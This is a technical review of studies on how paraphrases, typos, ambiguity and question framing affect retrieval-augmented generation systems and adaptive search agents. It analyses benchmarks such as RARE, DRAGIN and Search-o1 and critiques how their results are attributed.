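Muthyam replaced passages with random ones, which isolates the effect of the passages. But random passages are less misleading than real near misses, and the experimenter chooses how many to replace. The best comparison is between the passages the system retrieves for the original question and those it retrieves for the changed one, because they contain its real mixture of evidence, near misses and irrelevant text.

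### Paraphrases with the same passages

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, used this kind of control to study how often reworded questions get different information, and which component is responsible. In one of its examples, one bank customer asks "How do I close my savings account?" and another asks what steps to take to shut the account down.

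The team had Llama 3.1 70B paraphrase questions from six sets and used five paraphrases of each question for the evaluation. A dense retriever, E5, found five passages for each paraphrase, and Llama 3.1 8B answered without random sampling. A language model judged whether pairs of answers conveyed the same information. In a second run, Llama 3.1 8B received each paraphrase with the passages retrieved for the original question.

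The table gives the disagreement between answers, which is 100 minus the judged consistency. The overlap column gives the Jaccard similarity of the passages retrieved for two paraphrases, which is the number of passages the two lists share divided by the number of distinct passages across both.

| Questions | Passage overlap | Disagreement, separate searches | Disagreement, same passages | Reduction |
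|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 22.2 | 11.5 | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 37.5 | 28.1 | 25% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 34.5 | 23.6 | 32% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 51.8 | 30.3 | 42% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 37.2 | 25.8 | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 46.8 | 31.8 | 32% |

Paraphrases often retrieved different passages. The overlap was 32.5%, which means that two lists of five shared about two or three passages. Yet giving every paraphrase the same passages removed only 25–48% of the disagreement, or about 35% on average. By this measure, the generator's response to the wording contributes more to the disagreement than the retriever's.

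That does not necessarily contradict the correlations on Natural Questions, because answers can disagree without any loss of accuracy. Two correct answers can give different information, especially on ELI5 and in this study's version of Natural Questions, where the answers run to several sentences. Two wrong answers can also disagree. The team also measured accuracy for the original questions, the paraphrases, and the paraphrases with fixed passages. It changed very little between the three, so there was hardly any lost accuracy to attribute to the retriever.

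Accuracy can stay level when the retrieved passages change because an answer often appears in more than one passage. If a paraphrase replaces two of the five passages, the five may still contain the answer. Low overlap therefore shows that the retriever is sensitive to wording, but not that it misses the evidence needed to answer. Overlap also doesn't predict disagreement across the six sets, since TriviaQA has the second-lowest overlap and the least disagreement.

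A small loss of accuracy could have gone undetected. Nearly all the exact-match scores in the paper are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per set. With so few questions, chance alone could shift a score by several points.

The retriever also causes some of the disagreement that remains when the passages are fixed. If the search for the original question fails to find the evidence, all five paraphrases get the same inadequate passages, and the generator may guess differently each time. The fixed-passage test attributes this disagreement to the generator because it isolates only the effect of passages changing with the wording. Such failed searches were probably common on MuSiQue, where the system matched the reference answer exactly for only 8% of the original questions. A retriever that found the evidence more often might remove some of this disagreement, even if its results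 changed just as much when questions were reworded.

The experiment also covers only one order of repair. It doesn't test one fixed wording in the prompt with the passages that each paraphrase retrieved. Without that test, nobody can calculate the average over both orders, and the retriever's share of the disagreement could be higher or lower than 35%.

Another result from the same study shows why the improvement from fixing one component doesn't measure how much of the disagreement that component causes. The team trained the generator to give similar answers to paraphrases and left the retriever alone. On TriviaQA, this reduced disagreement by 61%, from 22.2 to 8.7, while holding the passages fixed had reduced it by 48%. The two reductions add up to more than 100% because some disagreements can be removed either by keeping the passages the same or by making the generator less sensitive to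 changes in them. The training also rewarded correct answers and raised exact match from 56% to 77%, so it did more than reduce sensitivity to wording.

### Counting errors by stage

A simpler method is to check, for each wrong answer, whether the right passage was in the prompt. *Robust Multilingual RAG under Query Perturbations* (Ranjbar and Baghbani, 2026) does this for a system that answers English and Persian questions about films. The system searches 31,564 film records using BM25 combined with a dense retriever, and gives the top five to Qwen2 7B. The questions are about simple facts, such as a film's director or year of release.

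The team wrote 120 questions about 20 films and made six altered versions of each, with changes such as misspelled titles, misplaced spaces, and Arabic letters in place of similar Persian ones. Accuracy fell from 84.17% on the original questions to 72.08% on the altered ones. The 201 wrong answers to altered questions break down as follows.

| Position of the right record | Wrong answers | Share |
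|---|---|---|
| Not in the top five | 146 | 73% |
| Second to fifth | 52 | 26% |
| First | 3 | 1% |

Ranjbar and Baghbani conclude that missing evidence is the main cause of failure, but warn that the categories describe what was in the prompt and do not prove what caused each error.

The middle row is hard to assign. The generator had the right record but did not produce the right answer, which would normally count as a generator error. But in 48 of the 52 cases, the search had also returned a second record for the same film with different details. The generator may have copied those details correctly, in which case the fault is the duplicate record in the collection.

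A larger problem is that the 73% covers all wrong answers, including those the system would have given anyway. The system got 19 of the 120 original questions wrong. At that rate, it would get 114 of 720 unaltered questions wrong, so the alterations added only about 87 of the 201 errors. If missing records caused all 114 of the other errors, then only 32 of the 146 errors in the top row were added by the alterations, and missing records would explain just 37% of the 87 added errors. The true share is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the breakdown, which covers only the altered questions.

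The figures are much clearer for errors in English film titles. These errors led to 75 wrong answers to 160 questions, and in 73 of those cases the right record was missing from the top five. At most two of the added wrong answers can therefore belong to the other categories, whatever the error rate on the original questions was. At the overall error rate of 15.8%, about 25 of the 75 wrong answers would have occurred anyway. That leaves about 50 added wrong answers, of which at least 48 came with a missing record.

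The retriever's share is unlikely to get much closer to 100% than this, and the task helps to explain why it is so high. A film title is often the only useful clue in the question, so one wrong letter can make the search fail. Once the right record is at the top of the list, the generator only has to copy a name or a year from a labelled field, and it almost never fails. With a biomedical question, even after a successful search, the generator has to find the relevant sentence in an abstract and work out how it answers the question, so a change of wording has more chances to cause a mistake.

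The same search errors also reduce accuracy by different amounts depending on what happens after the search. Ranjbar and Baghbani compared Qwen2 with a program that simply copies the requested field from the top record. Both used the same rankings, but the alterations lowered the program's accuracy by 15.1 points and Qwen2's by 12.1. Qwen2 saw five records instead of one, so it could still answer when the right record had slipped to second or third place. The comparison does not separate the effect of the extra records from that of the model's ability to choose between them.

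## Can a changed question produce a wrong answer when the right passage is supplied?

In tasks harder than copying a director's name from the right film record, a changed question can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it has the right passage. Whether this happens depends a good deal on the kind of change. The evidence comes from tests that keep the passages fixed and change only the question.

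### Answers from gold passages

When given only gold passages, the three generators that Perçin and colleagues tested mostly recovered from typos, but ambiguous wording still lowered their accuracy across the question sets. Redundant text in the question did little harm on the general question sets but sharply lowered accuracy on BioASQ.

The right passage can make up for a misspelled name, but it helps less when the question is ambiguous, as in "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" A page about the festival may give its usual month, this year's dates and the dates of a postponed year, and the question doesn't make clear which of these the user wants.

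Unnatural phrasing does not explain the losses. The team measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model (here GPT-2 Large) predicts a text, and found it was lower for the redundant, formal and ambiguous rewrites than for the original questions. Distance in meaning does not fully explain the losses either. The redundant questions were furthest from the originals by an automatic measure of similarity, but ambiguity and heavy typos did more harm in many cases.

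Accuracy from memory did not predict accuracy with gold passages. Mistral 7B's closed-book results varied across question sets, yet it was the best of the three models at answering from gold passages. A closed-book test is therefore a poor guide to how well a generator will answer reworded questions in a RAG system.

Some of the BioASQ losses may have occurred because the model failed to recall the answer from its training, rather than because it misread the supplied passage. If the oracle setting cut documents to 100 words, as the full system did, many medical abstracts lost their final sentences, which usually give the conclusion.

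### Scattered representations

Perçin and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of one of the generators, Llama 3.1 8B. A language model represents its prompt as vectors, one for each token at each layer. The team took the last layer's vector for the final token of each BioASQ prompt and plotted these vectors in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most.

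The points for redundant and ambiguous questions were more scattered than those for the original questions. Every version had the same gold passages, so only the change in the question could have caused the extra scatter. The pattern was similar when BGE retrieved the passages.

This fits the accuracy results, since redundancy and ambiguity also did the most harm on BioASQ when retrieval barely changed. But it does not show that the scatter causes wrong answers. The question comes after the passages in the prompt, so the final vector comes soon after the changed text and can move without changing the answer. A stronger test would replace the vectors for a reworded question with those for the original and check whether this restores the correct answer.

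### When the rewrite asks for something else

Some apparent failures to use the right passage come from rewrites that changed the answer. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, a language model paraphrased a question about a person's nationality (American) as one about their ethnic background. The researchers then added the correct answer to the paraphrasing prompt and instructed the model that every paraphrase must have that answer.

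The difference on HotpotQA was large:

| Questions | Exact match | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| Paraphrases written with the answer in view | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| Paraphrases written without it | 27.4% | 35.4% |

The team concludes that many of the paraphrases written without the answer changed the meaning of the question. A paraphraser that sees the answer might also add helpful clues, although the team found no case of the answer itself leaking. Each paraphrase had its own search in this comparison, so the loss does not come from the generator alone. Still, changes in meaning may also have affected the oracle results for ambiguity, because GPT-4o did not see the answers when it wrote the deliberately unclear questions for Perçin and colleagues.

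Careful paraphrases harmed accuracy much less in the same team's fixed-passage test, although those passages did not always contain the evidence.

| Questions | Answer match, original | Answer match, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| HotpotQA | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| MuSiQue | 12.0% | 15.0% |

The average loss is about 0.6 points, which chance alone could easily produce in question sets this small, although many individual answers changed with the wording.

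### How RARE tests questions and documents

A larger benchmark, *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), seems to support the view that generators cope better with altered questions than with altered documents. The team tested nine models on specialized and recent material drawn from annual reports by large American companies (the paper gives both 150 and 199 as the count), 114 OECD economic surveys, and 214 reports by recipients of US housing funds. They divided these documents into nearly 40,000 passages of about 600 tokens each.

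To write questions automatically, the team had GPT-4.1 extract facts as triplets of an entity, a relation and another entity, along with the sentence that supports each fact. A question about one fact might ask for Luxembourg's inflation rate in 2023. Other questions link facts from different passages through a shared entity. For example, one passage might say that a fuel tax would reduce reliance on petrol cars, and another that this reliance drives transport emissions. The question would ask which tax would cut the main source of those emissions.

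Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the questions and answers for reasonableness, clarity and correctness, and the team kept those that scored above 3 out of 5 on every measure. This left 48,322 questions, 42,295 for training and 6,027 for testing. The experiments used about 6,000 questions, half of them on single facts.

The team changed the questions in four ways:

- **Characters:** letter-level errors.
- **Words:** typos and synonyms.
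- **Grammar:** a language model restructures the sentence but keeps its meaning.
- **Irrelevant information:** a language model adds text that does not bear on the question.

One change to the documents, back-translation, rewords a passage but keeps the answer. The other deletes the answer and leaves the rest of the passage intact. The original questions were also tested with real search results, using the top three passages from each of three dense retrievers.

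A response scores 1 if it meets the rule below and 0 otherwise. The rule depends on whether the model can answer the question without any passages.

| Passages supplied | Model knows the answer | Model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original or reworded passage with the answer | Must answer correctly | Must answer correctly |
| Passage with the answer deleted | Must answer correctly | Must decline |
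| Real search results | Must answer correctly | Must answer correctly if the answer is there, otherwise decline |

An answer counts as correct if it matches or contains the reference answer, or if an embedding model gives the two texts a similarity above 0.9. The similarity check accepts paraphrases, but it may also accept a wrong figure that looks much like the right one.

The query score is the average over changed questions with the correct passage. The document score is the average over changed documents with the original question.

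| Model | Query score | Document score | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

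Zeng and colleagues call documents the weakest point because the document score is lower than the query score for every model, whatever its size or family. (For Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, the score with real search results is lower still.)

### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Neither score measures a drop from a baseline. GPT-4.1, with a query score of 0.645, failed on about 35% of the altered questions, but it would also have failed on some of the originals because the questions are difficult and half of them require facts from several passages.

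The document score also combines the ability to find the answer in a reworded passage with the ability to decline when the answer has been deleted and the model does not already know it. Generators often fail to decline when the evidence is missing.

Suppose a model, given the original passages, answers 62% of the original questions correctly and 60% of the altered ones. Its query score is 0.60, but altering the questions lowered its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Suppose it also scores 0.58 with reworded passages and 0.30 when the answer is missing. If these two scores count equally, its document score is 0.44. That is lower than its query score almost entirely because the model often fails to decline when the answer is missing.

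The document score is even harder to interpret because the prompt conflicts with the scoring rule. The team instructs models to answer strictly from the passages and to return "no such info" if the passages are unrelated to the question. But the scoring rule requires a model that can answer without the passage to do so even after the team has deleted the answer from it, so the model would fail if it followed the prompt. This probably affects few questions, because the facts are so specialized that models can seldom give them without the passage.

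Zeng and colleagues compare each kind of change with the unaltered version, which is better evidence than the two scores. All the document changes lowered performance significantly. The team concludes that changes to the questions had less effect, but bases this on a higher p-value in an analysis of variance. A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if the change had no effect, so it does not give the size of the loss.

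Among the changes to questions, those to words did the most harm. This category includes synonyms as well as typos, so the result need not conflict with the recovery from light typos in the oracle tests. If "income" replaced "revenue" in a financial question, the question would ask for a different figure, which the same report probably also contains. Supplying the correct passage does not prevent that mistake and may make it more likely.

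Larger models had higher query scores within all three families. Without the baseline, this could mean either that they handle changed wording better or that they answer more questions correctly regardless of wording.

*RARE* therefore supports the view that poor documents impair generators more than altered questions do. It does not measure how much of the damage from a misspelled question comes from retrieval, because the team altered the documents directly instead of using the changed question to retrieve them.

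### Positive and negative medical questions

Patients may ask whether a treatment works or whether it doesn't, and the same trials should lead to the same conclusion either way. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two medical models.

The team started from 368 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Instead of using a retriever, they gave the models the abstracts of trials that experts had already chosen for each review (about five per review). A program inserted each treatment and condition into matching templates, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Other templates covered safety, cost, and the opinions of friends, doctors and AI systems.

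Each review had 12 single questions and a four-turn conversation, which gave 5,888 pairs in technical language. The team also wrote plain-language versions of two of the questions for 363 reviews, adding 726 pairs for a total of 6,614.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each answer by whether it implied that the medical outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two answers agreed if they received the same label. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the team also asked the positive question twice as a baseline.

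| Questions | Agreement, positive question twice | Agreement, positive and negative |
|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single technical questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Technical conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| Two question types, technical language | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Two question types, plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% |

Overall, answers to positively and negatively framed versions of a question disagreed 28.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% for answers to the same question. The 4.2-point difference is statistically significant and appeared in every model, but framing accounts for about 15% of the disagreement between the two versions. Random variation in the answers and errors by the judge probably explain much of the rest.

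Opposite framings reduced the overlap in cited trials by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the added disagreement probably came mainly from how the models interpreted the same evidence.

Some of the paired questions differ slightly in meaning, since evidence that a treatment is "good for" a condition can differ from evidence that it is "harmful for" it. But the effect was largest for "How effective" and "How ineffective", which are nearly the same question, so differences in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

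Agreement fell more in conversations, by 7.7 points, and the drop generally grew with each turn. By the last turn, the user has cited a friend's experience, praised or criticized the treatment, and announced a decision. The conversations therefore test persuasion as well as wording, and the model's own earlier answers may make the two conversations differ more.

The team did not ask the negative question twice, so some of the loss of agreement may occur because negative questions produce less stable answers, rather than because they push models towards the opposite conclusion. The study also measures whether answers agree, not whether they are correct, so two matching answers could both be wrong.

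The judge also makes mistakes. On a related but harder task, it chose the right label for 66.7% of 216 questions, and the team did not systematically check its labels against human judgments. Random errors would lower agreement in both columns and probably hide part of the framing effect. But if the wording of an answer affected the judge's labels, the effect could look larger than it is.

Yun and colleagues found no significant difference between plain and technical language, either in baseline agreement or in the effect of framing. Two answers to a plain question agreed about as often as two answers to a technical one, but this comparison does not show whether a plain question and its technical version get the same answer.

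### What a correct passage can repair

A correct passage can supply information that a reworded question leaves out. In one of the study's examples, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" becomes "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". A generator given the right abstracts can identify which treatments they tested. A retriever has to find those abstracts from the vaguer words, and may return trials of other treatments. Yun and colleagues make the same point about their fixed abstracts. Plain language may therefore cause errors mainly by disrupting retrieval, as light typos seem to, although this study did not test retrieval.

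The right passage helps much less when the question's wording leaves the user's intention unclear or suggests a conclusion. In the medical test, only the framing changed, so its effect must come from the generator. Ambiguity affects both the generator and the retriever, because it lowers accuracy even with gold passages and makes retrievers miss more of them.

Adding redundant text to general questions mainly disrupts the search, but on biomedical questions, much of the problem would remain even if the retriever found every relevant article.

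## What happens when the model itself decides when and what to search?

In a single-lookup system, the retriever runs once, on the user's words. In adaptive RAG, the language model decides whether to search and with what query. It can skip the search if it can answer without one, or search several times if the answer depends on facts from several pages. The wording of the question can then affect whether the model searches and what it searches for. It can also affect every later search, because the model writes each new query after reading the earlier results.

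Letting the model decide when and what to search could make a system more fragile, since one early mistake can send all the later searches in the wrong direction. It could also make the system less fragile, because the model may search for "Claiborne" when the user types "Claiborme", and can try again if it finds nothing useful.

### Two ways to start a search

Jang and colleagues tested two designs. The system in *DRAGIN* (2024) searches when the model seems unsure of what it is writing. It calculates a score for each token of the draft answer:

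score = entropy × attention × content-word flag

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Attention is the largest weight that any later token gives to this one, a rough measure of how much the rest of the text depends on it. The flag is 0 for words such as "the" and 1 for others. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops writing, searches, and continues from that point with the results in its prompt. It builds the query from the words in the question and draft that receive the most attention at that moment.

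Jang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6. In an invented example, an entropy of 1.2 and an attention of 0.6 give a score of 0.72, which starts a search. If a rewording lowers the attention to 0.45, the score falls to 0.54 and no search starts. DRAGIN also copies words into its query, so a misspelled word in the question can end up there.

In *Search-o1* (2025), the model writes its own search queries while it reasons. The system pauses the reasoning, runs the search, condenses the retrieved documents, and inserts the condensed text before the model continues. No preset threshold determines when to search, and the model can correct a misspelling or rephrase a question before it searches.

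### Does adaptive search lose more accuracy?

Jang and colleagues' benchmark has 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD mostly require one fact, while those from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue require several. Each question has six machine-made variants: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelled, and ungrammatical. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 variants; one passed 96% of them and the other 98%.

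Twelve volunteers also rewrote 100 questions from each set, with two rewrites per question. They saw each answer so that they wouldn't change the question's meaning, but their instructions allowed them to drop or add information. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers who often use AI tools, so other people may word their questions differently.

The generators were Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Most tests used BM25 for retrieval. Accuracy here means answer match. In one BM25 test on 2WikiMultiHopQA, spelling errors lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B with Search-o1 from 63.4% to 50.6%. The table gives averages over three runs on the same set and includes a system that always searches once.

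| Model | Method | Original | Misspelled | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single lookup | 39.1% | 21.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DRAGIN | 41.0% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Search-o1 | 20.6% | 17.3% | 13.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Single lookup | 28.6% | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| QwQ-32B | DRAGIN | 31.8% | 22.3% | 22.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Search-o1 | 62.2% | 49.0% | 57.5% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that adaptive RAG is highly vulnerable to changes of wording. Its losses are large, but so are those of single lookup. With QwQ-32B, spelling errors lower Search-o1's accuracy by 13.2 points and single lookup's by 11.9. As a share of the original score, Search-o1 loses half as much (21% against 42%), and it is still far more accurate on misspelled questions than single lookup is on the original questions.

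Results on the other datasets are similar. Spelling errors lowered QwQ-32B's score by an average of 9.2 points (17%) with Search-o1 and 8.4 points (26%) with single lookup. These averages exclude Natural Questions, where Search-o1's score on the original questions varied too much between runs to serve as a baseline. Letting a capable model run its own searches therefore doesn't seem to add much fragility, but it doesn't remove the problem.

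With Search-o1, spelling errors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 3.3 points. But the model had few correct answers to lose, because it correctly answered barely half as many of the original questions as it did with a single lookup.

Replacing BM25 with the dense retriever Contriever did not help. With Contriever, Search-o1 using QwQ-32B scored 59.2% on the original questions, 45.8% on misspelled ones and 43.4% on human rewrites. The 59.2% appears to cover all 500 questions, while only 100 of them have human rewrites, so part of the 15.8-point drop on human rewrites could come from the choice of questions. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop that large. The drop of only 4.7 points on human rewrites with BM25 is harder to explain, and Jang and colleagues do not discuss it.

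### When rewording changes the decision to search

In 55% of cases from one of the sets, human rewrites changed the 32-billion-parameter model's decision on whether to search. This figure seems to include a question if either of its two rewrites changes the decision. If so, the rate for a single rewrite is between 27.5% and 55%.

Some flips could be random, because the main tests sampled the model's output at a temperature of 0.7. To check this, Jang and colleagues repeated the measurement on SQuAD at several temperatures. The flip rate was 45.5% at 0.7 and 44.6% at 0. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so a repeated question should nearly always get the same decision, and nearly all the flips must come from the wording.

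A flipped search decision does harm mainly when the model skips a search on a question it cannot answer from memory. If the model knows the fact, skipping the search does no harm, and an unnecessary search mostly wastes time. Such harmful skips happened on at most 9.4% of questions across the machine-made variants, with spelling errors among the worst causes. The damage from rewording is smaller than that figure, because some of the skipped searches would have found nothing and the model also skips some needed searches when the wording is unchanged. Skipped searches can therefore explain part of a 13-point loss in accuracy, but not all of it.

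### Searches that drift off course

In search drift, a model's queries gradually move away from what the user wanted to know. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a question that asks which film had the older director, *Harvest: 3,000 Years* or *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert*. The human rewrite asks who was born first. The table shows what the model searched for under each wording, and the last two columns show whether each search returned any of the needed evidence.

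| Search | Original question | Human rewrite | Similarity | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Director of *Priscilla* | Same words, without a comma | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Director of *Harvest* | Same words | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Birth year of the director of *Harvest* | Director of *Harvest*, with "movie" added | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo | Director of *Harvest*, with "korean movie" added | 0.13 | Yes | No |

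The first two searches are practically the same, so the clumsy wording of the rewrite does not yet matter. In the third, the model makes a planning mistake by asking for the director of *Harvest* again, although it has just run that search. The retriever then fails too. It no longer finds the evidence, even though the third query differs from the second mainly by the word "movie". In the fourth search, the model wrongly adds "korean", although *Harvest* is an Ethiopian film by Haile Gerima.

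The run with the original question also goes wrong, since Giuliano Carnimeo was an Italian director who made neither film. The similarity of 0.13 therefore compares two bad searches. Jang and colleagues measure drift as distance from the model's searches for the original wording, and those searches are not always right.

### Testing the causal chain

Jang and colleagues use the human rewrites to trace a chain of causes in which short and unusual wording makes the searches drift, the searches then retrieve different documents, the needed evidence goes missing, and the answer is wrong. They support each link with a Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two measures. These are the values for Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where "similarity" means the average similarity between searches for the rewrite and searches for the original.

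| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Length of the rewrite and similarity | 0.29 |
| How unexpected the model finds the rewrite, and similarity | −0.15 |
| Similarity and change in the retrieved documents | −0.75 |
| Similarity and share of searches that miss the evidence | −0.35 |
| Share of searches that miss the evidence and accuracy relative to the original | −0.20 |

The −0.75 correlation is the least informative of these, because different queries usually return different documents. It matters more to the user whether the new documents lack the evidence and whether the answer suffers, and those links are much weaker. If the links formed a simple linear chain with no other route between wording and answer, the correlation between its two ends would be the product of the correlations along it. For the length of the rewrite, that product is 0.29 × (−0.35) × (−0.20), or about 0.02, so length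 would be almost useless for predicting which rewrites lose accuracy.

That is partly a limit of correlations, which can be low even if missed evidence causes most of the average loss. With about 200 rewrites, each correlation also has a standard error of about 0.07. Some searches that miss the evidence do no harm, because a later search finds it or the model can answer without it.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Missed evidence can cause drift as well as result from it, because a model that has just failed to find something has to try a different query. The fourth search for the rewrite above, for example, came after a miss. Jang and colleagues also find that later searches miss the evidence more often, but most runs that reach a fifth or sixth search have not yet succeeded.

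Drift can occur without a retriever. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared two groups of changes that preserve the answer, using mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions with the evidence supplied. The first group was paraphrases and synonyms, and the second was reordering, reformatting and irrelevant sentences. Across 68 combinations of model, task and prompting method, the first group changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the second. In a follow-up on another model, paraphrases and synonyms left the model's first action unchanged, but its written reasoning diverged from the second step on. This resembles the *Priscilla* example, in which the first two searches matched. The finding suggests that part of the drift in adaptive RAG begins in the model, before the retriever makes any mistake.

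### Changing one search query

A stronger test changes a search query but not the user's question. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini remove, add or replace one word in the first search of each run, then counted how many correct answers became wrong. Because the model still reads the original question, the added errors must start with the search.

The paper's own system, also called RE-Searcher, has to state a goal for each search and then judge whether the results meet it. If they don't, it refines the query and tries again. In one run, a search returned a novel with the same title as the work in question, and the model corrected this by changing a single keyword. Training rewards the model for correct answers, the right format, and judgments that match GPT-4o-mini's. Without the last reward, the model's judgments of its search results were close to guesswork.

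When the first search was disturbed, RE-Searcher lost fewer answers than Search-R1, an earlier trained search agent of the same size, by a margin of 8.57%. The 7-billion-parameter version lost about as many as GPT-4o. So an agent can often recover from one bad query. It is less clear that goals and self-checks are the reason, because Fu and colleagues did not repeat the disturbance test on a version trained without the reward for good judgments. In their other tests, that reward raised average accuracy by only about 0.8 points.

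### Why a plain rerun matters

Some of the answers that became wrong in this experiment would have changed anyway. Fu and colleagues ran each agent twice on the same unchanged questions, and the larger RE-Searcher answered 8.74% of them correctly in only one of the two runs. The first run should be the correct one in about half of those cases, so repeating a run with nothing changed would turn a right answer wrong on about 4.4% of the questions. Losses after a query is changed can be attributed to the change only if they exceed this rate.

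The rerun baseline is the amount of change when the same question is asked twice. It matters more for adaptive systems than for single lookup, because a fixed retriever returns the same passages for the same query, while an agent that samples its output may write a different query each time it gets the same question.

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewording on commercial assistants. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, for product recommendations such as the best customer-management software. The table gives the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the sets of recommended brands.

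| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same question asked again | 0.50–0.61 |
| Same question to the other company's model | 0.33 |
| Superficial rewording ("best CRM" and "top CRM") | 0.288 |
| Rewording that narrows or shifts the request | 0.135 |

Rewording only partly explains the low overlap of 0.288. Even when the question stays the same, 39–50% of the combined list differs between runs (first row), compared with 71% after a superficial rewording. Rerunning a question thus produces more than half as much disagreement as rewording it. The additional disagreement from rewording is still substantial, and setting the models to reason for longer did not reduce it.

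Jack and colleagues measured the baseline on 50 questions and tested paraphrases of about 20 others, so the two sets of questions may differ in how stable their answers are. They asked every paraphrase 20 times and could have calculated a baseline from those runs instead. Requests for recommendations have no single correct answer, so the study doesn't measure lost accuracy. Jack and colleagues work at Unusual, a vendor in this market.

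A much larger study supports the baseline. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, asking each question 50 times per engine and country. Two answers to the same question shared 60% of their combined items on average, and they named a different item first 32% of the time.

Whether the search causes this variation depends on the system. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) attributes essentially all of the variation in Reddit's own answer engine to the documents retrieved, because the answers barely change when the sources are the same. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers differed even when the reported search query and the cited sites were identical. Such pairs of answers averaged 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same items in the same order, compared with 0.73 for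 all pairs of ChatGPT answers.

The baseline also suggests that much of the variation in search counts that Jang and colleagues found for QwQ-32B with Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably occurs on any rerun. The number of searches per question changed by an average of 79% when the question was misspelled, but it changed by 83% when the question became a command, such as "Name the child of the director", and the commands did not lower accuracy. The loss of accuracy under spelling errors is better supported, since the averages for this set moved by only one or two points between runs.

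### Retriever, search query or neither?

When an adaptive system fails to find the evidence, the cause may be the model's search query rather than the retriever, as in an example from *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025). A user typed "chris cornell she's going to change the world", hoping to identify a song from its lyrics. The answer is "Can't Change Me", but the agent, Search-R1, mistook the lyric for a title, searched for that title, and ended up with Eric Clapton, who is known for "Change the World".

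To separate the causes, one can rerun the failed search with a clear, correct query. If the same retriever now finds the passage, the model's query was probably poor. If it still misses, the retriever is at fault. When the model skipped the search, one can force it to search and see whether the answer becomes correct. Jang and colleagues count any search that doesn't return the evidence as a retrieval failure, so their measure mixes poor queries with retriever mistakes. A high failure rate is weaker evidence against the retriever in an adaptive system than in a single lookup, where the user's words are the query.

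Agents also fail after a successful search. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on difficult questions that need evidence from several documents. The agents saw a list of titles with short previews and had to open a page to read it. The researchers varied the evidence rather than the questions' wording, and in half of the runs they added a wrong hint to the conversation.

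Agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs, even when a page with the answer was listed at the top of their first search results. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy over unaided search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 points for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs with the passage in the prompt, Nemotron still kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

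Better retrieval helps an agent only if it reads what it finds, then stops searching and answers. In a separate comparison with the wrong hint, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5, with a margin of error of about five points.

### Do agents correct typos and recover?

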